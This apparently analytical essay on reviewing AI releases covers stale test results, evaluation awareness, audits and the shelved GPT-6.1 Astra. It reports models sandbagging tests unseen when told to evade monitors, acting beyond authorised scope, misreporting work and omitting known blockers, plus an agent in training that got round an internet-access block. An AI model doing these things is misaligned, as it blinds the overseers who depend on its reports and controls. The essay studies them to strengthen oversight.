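A developer may also change a safeguard because a test went badly. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the version OpenAI released that November, reports that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it then adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. That is a sensible response, but it means some of the earlier results are out of date. Staff would need to repeat the jailbreak tests and check whether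 the model now refuses more harmless requests.

A file can go out of date even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules, treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to prompt it or connect it to better tools.

The framework requires the written justification for a release to list foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that a change, such as further training or a new integration, has materially undermined the basis for accepting the risk. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

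Six months between checks is long compared with the time between releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, planned another version for October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after the first. OpenAI also considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, although people may keep using the old one. Between checks, someone has to notice that the risk has changed. The US military's rule about repeating the vetting of a target had the same weak point.

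### Too few tests, and tests the model recognises

Short test periods leave the people approving a release with incomplete information. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, wrote in April 2025 that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software. It expected that more effort could get better performance from the model. The Financial Times report said that staff and outside groups sometimes had only days for evaluations that once took months.

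More time helps most with rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in a share $p$ of tasks, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent tests is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of showing up in 1,000 tests and more than a 99% chance in 54,000. A fault that appears once in a million tasks has only a 5% chance of showing up in 54,000 tests. If the tests miss it, even the most senior reviewer can't find it by reading the file, but it would still occur about 100 times in every 100 million tasks after release.

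A longer test does not help if the model can tell that it is a test and behaves better for that reason. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $r$ of real tasks, recognises a share $a$ of the tests and always behaves well in those. The testers will then measure a rate of

$$r(1-a)$$

If a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those, its developers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If the next version recognises 90%, they will measure 1% and may report that misbehaviour has halved, although the rate in real tasks is still 10%.

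The example is invented, but GPT-6.2 Astra raises the same concern. According to the passages thezvi quotes, it showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, but performed about the same on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people intend. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean the company is losing ground. They could mean that, but only if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. AISI said that awareness of being in a simulation might have influenced GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, and a model that thinks an attack is simulated might attack more readily than it would if it thought the attack was real.

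OpenAI also checks whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. It reported that GPT-6 Astra, when told to evade the monitors, could deliberately do badly in capability tests without being detected. OpenAI had not shown that the model does this unprompted, but a low score for a dangerous capability is weaker evidence if the model could have produced it on purpose. A fresh test of the same kind would have the same weakness, which limits the third position here as camouflage limits a new satellite photograph. Testers need a different method, such as comparing test behaviour with records of real use.

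### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May 2025, describes the best-documented case of a release that went ahead despite doubts. On 24 and 25 April, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

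OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not call the problem sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions, despite the good results. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

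The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This was partly an override, because someone had raised a concern before the decision, but the concern was much vaguer than an alert that a record is old. The information was also incomplete in a way that misled the approvers. Users' approval counted in the update's favour, but it was partly a symptom of the fault, because people often like flattery. A more senior approver with the same file would have seen two encouraging results and one vague doubt. She might have done better by asking the testers to show her the conversations that bothered them.

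OpenAI's changes draw on more than one position. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and would block a launch over behaviour problems even when impressions were the only evidence. It would also add sycophancy evaluations to supply the missing information. The account gives no figure for how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. If they have such doubts about half of all updates, blocking on every doubt would hold back many sound updates, whereas spending a day investigating each one might be manageable.

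### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the opposite choice in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October. This account comes mainly from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave The Wall Street Journal, which other outlets summarised. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

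In some tests the model continued a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on what Jain called laziness, the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would not stop when it should. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but does not identify them.

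Unlike the testers in 2025, the people who doubted this model had measurements of the behaviour that worried them, which probably made it easier to refuse the release. The timing probably helped too. Three days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent in training had got round a block on internet access, and the company then halted much of the work on its most capable models. That agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but releasing a model that exceeded its authority would have looked especially reckless that week.

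OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a heated contest with Anthropic for business customers, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The case is evidence that a company can refuse a release under commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence for senior review, because it is unclear from the public accounts who refused. Jain's team may have withdrawn the model before it reached the Safety Advisory Group, or the chief executive may have turned it down.

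The refusal led to a delay of weeks. GPT-6 Astra remained OpenAI's flagship until the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

GPT-6.2 had a weakness similar to one that had stopped GPT-6.1. In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception", apparently the same fault. Perhaps GPT-6.2 was much better than GPT-6.1 on this but still worse than GPT-6. Or perhaps OpenAI accepted a fault in November that it had found unacceptable in September, because the model did better on scope or because the safeguards were stronger. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests to tell.

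OpenAI had also stopped work at an earlier stage that summer. According to its *Path to Astra*, the company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting one on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place. These pauses came after harm had occurred, so they show a company reacting to an incident more than a reviewer catching a problem in a file.

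California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and cites 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested these allegations. A company could also refuse to release one model and still approve others too readily.

### What OpenAI's board heard about approvals in 2022

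An older dispute concerns whether OpenAI's leaders knew what had been approved. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, when OpenAI's directors were discussing three enhancements to GPT-4, chief executive Sam Altman told them that the joint board had approved all three, according to *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman’s Firing From OpenAI*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one.

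Hagey also reports that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that a director learned of this from an employee in a corridor after a long board meeting where nobody had mentioned it. Microsoft first told The New York Times that the tests had not used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had included an early version.

The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and Toner then left the board. In a 2024 interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, she said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said this made it basically impossible for the directors to know how well those processes worked.

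Bret Taylor, who had become the board's chair, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the old board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety or security. That conclusion does not rule out that the board received wrong information about a safety approval, because it could have been misinformed and still dismissed him for other reasons. But Toner was a party to the dispute, and the documents she asked for are not public.

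If her account is right, it gives some support to both senior review and independent checks. The directors had the authority to act, but the summary they heard was wrong about the two unapproved enhancements. Toner discovered this by asking for the original record. Any staff member with access could have done the same, but her board seat gave her the standing to insist on it.

### Refusals that stay private

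Outsiders can learn about a released model from its system card and, if something goes wrong, from user complaints, but they usually hear nothing about a model that was refused release, because staff retrain it and submit a later version. They learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had planned a launch and a senior employee explained the cancellation to a newspaper. Unreported refusals could be common or very rare.

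The few known cases therefore cannot show how often reviewers refuse a release. Even a full list of one company's decisions would at first leave its refusal rate very uncertain. If the company published 20 decisions in a row and all were approvals, its underlying refusal rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

The refusal rate also wouldn't show whether the reviewers are any good. A company may have an excellent process and no refusals at the final meeting because its staff withdraw weak models beforehand. Another may refuse a fifth of its models because staff submit them with almost no screening.

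False approvals are also easier to discover than false rejections. Millions of people used the GPT-4o update, so the false approval came to light within days. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have been safe behind OpenAI's monitoring, nobody will find out, because the public never used it. Companies can correct false approvals from experience but get almost no feedback on false rejections unless they keep testing the models they reject.

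Nearly all these decisions and disputes concern OpenAI, partly because it has published accounts of its own mistakes and partly because former directors and employees have talked about the company. This does not mean its reviewers are stricter or laxer than those at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, whose refusals to approve a release are even harder to see from outside.

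## What a senior review of an AI release would have to check

An invented release shows which changes between the tests and the launch matter, and who could notice them.

### Nineteen days between the tests and the launch

Suppose a company finishes its safety tests of checkpoint A on 1 September. It then keeps training the model until 10 September to make it better at long tasks, producing checkpoint B. On the 15th, engineers add web access. The product due to launch on the 20th is B with web access, which nobody has tested as a whole.

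| Result on 1 September | Does it still hold on 20 September? | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge useful for making a pathogen | No. Training may have added some, and the model can now look things up | Rerun on B with web access |
| Strong hacking skills | Yes, as a warning, but the skills may have grown | Keep the warning and rerun |
| Exceeds its instructions in 1% of tasks | Unknown. Long tasks and web access give it more chances | Rerun on B with web access |
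| Refuses 98% of harmful requests | Unknown. Further training can weaken refusals | Rerun on B with web access |
| Output filter blocks 95% of a stored set of harmful texts | Yes, if the filter is the same | Check the filter's version |
| No private records in the training data | Yes, for the data used by then | Check only the data added since |
| No test of whether the model obeys instructions hidden in web pages | There is no result | Write and run a new test |

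Evidence that a model can do something dangerous usually stays valid longer than evidence that it can't. More training and better tools tend to add abilities, so a test that showed a low level of a dangerous skill needs to be rerun after almost any change. Measures of behaviour, such as how often the model refuses requests, can rise or fall.

If the reruns take eight days and start on the 15th, they end on the 23rd and the launch is three days late. If the engineers had added web access on the 10th and then changed nothing, the same tests would have ended on the 18th. They could also have tested B without web access from the 10th, launched that version on time and added web access later. Neither option is available if the approver first sees the file on the 18th, so she needs to know about planned changes at least ten days before the launch.

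Staff might rerun only a sample to save time. Suppose the 1% figure came from 2,000 tasks, and a rerun of 200 finds that the model exceeds its instructions in 2 of them. The rate looks unchanged, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 3.6%, so the true rate could have tripled. A small sample can quickly detect a large change, but it is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

### With and without a list of versions

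Without a list, the approver might get a summary stating that the model passed its safety tests, exceeded its instructions in 1% of tasks and refused 98% of harmful requests. Each statement is true of checkpoint A. Most people of any rank would approve the release on that basis. An experienced approver might ask whether the results are for the version about to launch, and would then learn that they are not.

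With a list, she doesn't need to think of the question:

| Result | Version tested | Settings | Date | Matches the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds instructions in 1% of tasks | A | No web access | 28 August | No |
| Refuses 98% of harmful requests | A | No web access | 30 August | No |
| Filter blocks 95% of stored texts | Filter 3 | Stored texts | 20 August | Yes |
| Obeys instructions hidden in web pages | None | None | None | Not tested |

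A junior employee or a simple program could also spot these mismatches. That favours the third position, since the list does more than the approver's rank to reveal outdated results. Rank matters once a mismatch is found, because someone has to decide whether to postpone the launch, remove web access, release the product to a few customers or accept the risk, and the product team may not listen to a junior employee.

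Software should fill in the version column. It can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the model's files changes, once at the test and again before launch. If people type the versions in by hand, they may copy them from the release form, and the entries will match even if the testers used a different version. The hash must also cover the instructions, filters and tools around the model. Even correcting a typo in the welcome message would then change the hash, so the company needs rules on which changes require which tests, and it should write them before anyone knows whose launch they will delay.

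The list covers only the risks that someone recognised, so the row about web pages would be missing if nobody had realised that web access creates a new risk. A senior approver who has seen several launches may notice that the staff and the software have both left out a test.

### Arguments that staff update with the model

A list of versions shows only which results are old, while a safety case can show how much depends on them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces these structured arguments to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

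In the invented release, the company might argue that the product will rarely help anyone make a pathogen, because the model knows little about it and the filter blocks most of what it does know. Suppose checkpoint A gave useful help in 2% of attempts and the filter stopped 95% of those answers, so that help got through in 0.1% of attempts. If B with web access gives useful help in 40% of attempts and the filter still stops 95% of those answers, help gets through in 2% of attempts, twenty times as often. The company's argument then no longer holds, even though the filter's test result is still valid.

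Staff can keep a safety case current by linking each claim to the results that support it and to the version tested. When the model changes, they reopen every claim that depends on an old result, and the approver does not sign until they have closed those claims. This takes much less work than rewriting the whole argument for each update.

A safety case also requires staff to show that the product is safe, whereas Thiokol's managers on the night before the Challenger launch felt they had to prove the booster would fail. But people who want to launch can write a persuasive safety case, so a red team with access to the model should try to disprove it.

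On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published safety guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines cover training the model to act as intended, containing it and monitoring it. They recommend tracking whether a model recognises tests, with thresholds that block further progress, and keeping records of its activity that nobody can edit later. Such records would also let an auditor check the dates in a release file against the original tests.

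The guidelines don't cover deployment, so in the invented release they could apply to the training that ended on 10 September but not to the web access added on the 15th. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thought full implementation would be far better than current practice, though perhaps still not enough.

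### Auditors who report to the board

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes an internal audit team that reports to the board instead of to the executives, on whom directors otherwise depend for information. A chief risk officer would tell the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit would tell it how far to trust that account. Schuett found no public sign that any leading AI developer had such a team.

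Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's tests may mislead. The developer may not test for some abilities, laboratory results may not carry over to real use, the people who build a model often test it themselves, and most tests measure behaviour without explaining it. The model may also have changed since the test. Schuett does not list this reason, but the same auditors could check whether the company has a rule about rerunning tests after further training, and whether staff followed it at recent launches.

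Internal auditors could not review a single launch thoroughly in 19 days. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) report in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, while major AI models come out about every 110 days, so about three launches would pass between audits. Gomez and colleagues also point out that audit findings go out of date, fastest when they concern a model's behaviour and slowest when they concern who may decide what. Internal audit is therefore better suited to finding that the last three launches all relied on old tests than to stopping the next launch.

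### Evaluators and auditors from outside

An outside evaluator who receives a copy of checkpoint A in August may never learn about checkpoint B, but one who works inside the company is more likely to notice it. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which can get access to checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Among other things, they will test whether training rewarded the model for working against its developers, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal that it was doing so.

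These first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they might miss a tool that engineers add just before a public launch. Apollo may publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a finding. OpenAI can't ask for this just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

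A government with early access to a model may also end up reviewing an old version. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), a June 2026 order asks developers for about a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in a draft. For a launch on 20 September, a month's access would start around 20 August, and 90 days' access on 22 June. The longer period would give officials more time, but they would spend most of it on an older model unless the company sent them each new version.

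Illinois went further in 2026 by enacting SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company meets the law's requirements for its safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor must have access to all necessary materials. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York require no such audit.

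A yearly audit comes after most launches, so it mainly affects later ones. But a developer must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In the invented release, the company would have to decide whether ten days of training and web access amount to a substantial modification. If the report gave no versions or dates, readers couldn't tell whether its results came from A or B.

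Large developers in Illinois must also let employees report concerns anonymously. They must update the employee monthly and give officers and directors a summary every quarter. Anonymity could protect a tester who knows the results are old, but if she reported the problem on 16 September, the directors might not hear about it until after the launch.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. One company's auditor could therefore require tests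 of the final product while another's accepted results from an earlier checkpoint, and both companies could claim to comply.

### Planting outdated results

A company can measure whether its approvers notice outdated results by planting some in review files. Staff would take files from past releases, replace some results with ones from an earlier checkpoint, and mix the altered files with unaltered ones. Approvers would know that such exercises take place but not which files were altered. The organisers would keep these files out of real launch reviews so that nobody releases a product based on an altered file.

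The planted errors should vary in difficulty. In some files, the version or date would clearly not match the product. In others, the model would match but the tools would be different. In the hardest files, an old result would carry a new date, and an approver could find the error only by asking for the original test record. An approver who catches nearly all of the first kind and none of the last is checking the file for visible mismatches but not checking its sources.

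To test whether the list helps, the company could attach it to a random half of the files. If approvers catch 60% of planted errors without it and 90% with it, about 32 altered files in each group would give the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 60% to 75% would take about 152 in each group. A company with three or four major launches a year would need to include smaller updates and spread the work over many approvers.

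The company should also count how many files without errors the approvers flag, as in the proposed experiment on reviewers' rank. This would help it tell whether approvers are noticing the errors or are just strict.

Exercises test what approvers can notice, so the company also needs a log of real decisions to see how they respond. For each refusal and override, the log should record which results were out of date, who decided, the reason given and what later tests found. The company should run the missing tests after every override, even if the launch seems to have gone well. It should also run them after every refusal, using the version that the approver refused. It will then learn whether its overrides are usually justified and whether its refusals delay sound products. Internal auditors could compare the log with launch dates to find decisions that nobody recorded.

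### Delay, competition and dependence on the company

The reruns in the invented release took three days, but real reviews can take longer and use more resources. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research, and that expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers. In November, OpenAI said new requirements, including safety cases, were slowing its releases. Schuett expects internal audit to delay some launches by weeks or months. He argues that such delays can also serve the company's interest, because a rushed release may damage its finances and reputation.

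The delay is easiest to justify when the review is selective. In the example, staff don't need to repeat the filter test or recheck all the training data. A company can also automate many of the tests it needs to rerun. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes OpenAI's plan in 2025 to use automated tests, backed by deeper reviews, to keep up with frequent updates. Automation can quickly repeat an old test on a new model, but someone still has to notice that web access calls for a new test.

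Competition is a harder objection, since a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall risk did not increase. In November 2026, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI has an obvious interest in holding its rivals to the same restrictions, but companies do face this problem. They could start by agreeing to publish the version, settings and date behind every safety result. This would take little effort and wouldn't require them to agree first on how much risk is acceptable. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up by early 2027 could require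 it.

Reviewers may also depend on the company they review. Schuett warns that senior managers can find informal ways to influence internal auditors. Outside auditors avoid that pressure but may want the company to hire them again. Gomez and colleagues see a greater conflict when an auditor also sells the company advice or tools. The Illinois law bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft, but the developer still chooses the auditor. A draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee the auditing organisations. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though she has a stake in the answer because she runs a firm that sells AI assurance.

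Even an honest outside reviewer may see only what the company provides. Gomez and colleagues describe a METR review of an Anthropic risk report that relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions rather than on direct inspection of the sensitive evidence. If those responses are wrong, METR and Anthropic make a shared-source error. The evaluator could reduce that risk by rerunning the tests behind a random sample of results on the final product. If 6 of 60 results were out of date, a sample of 10 would include at least one of them about 68% of the time.

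A review before launch can't cover later changes to the model, its instructions or its tools. A model with web access will also read pages that did not exist during the tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. A list of versions is therefore useful only if staff keep updating it after launch and someone has the authority to pause the product when a test result no longer holds.

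### Where the comparison with targeting fails

A company can withdraw many AI releases, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, so it can release a product in stages. Nobody can undo a missile strike on a school. Suppose users give a model 100 million tasks a day, and a fault appears once in a million tasks. If the company first releases the model to 1% of users, it should expect about five faults in five days, with an over 99% chance of at least one. It could then stop the release before the other 99% of users are exposed. This works only if the monitors recognise the fault and a few early cases do limited harm. An approver should be much stricter if a single case could be catastrophic.

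Outdated information is also easier to detect in an AI release than in military targeting. Other people changed the building in Minab, and the US military had to notice the change from a distance. An AI developer makes most of the changes to its own product and can record each one as it happens. It can also run the same test thousands of times on the exact version it plans to release. A company that releases a product based on outdated test results therefore has less excuse than a targeting staff that lacks a recent photograph.

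An approver with 1,000 targets has minutes for each, while one with a few major AI launches a year could spend several days on each, question the testers and read the original records. This makes senior review more promising for AI releases than for a long target list. But AI releases also call for more caution, because a faulty model can reach millions of users at once, while a strike on a wrong target harms the people at one site. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which a building photographed by satellite can't do.

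Some releases, like a strike, can't be undone. Schuett notes that a developer can't take back a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work. Other people can keep copies, remove the safeguards and train the model further. In the invented release, if the developer published the weights on 20 September, reruns ending on the 23rd would come too late to prevent the release.
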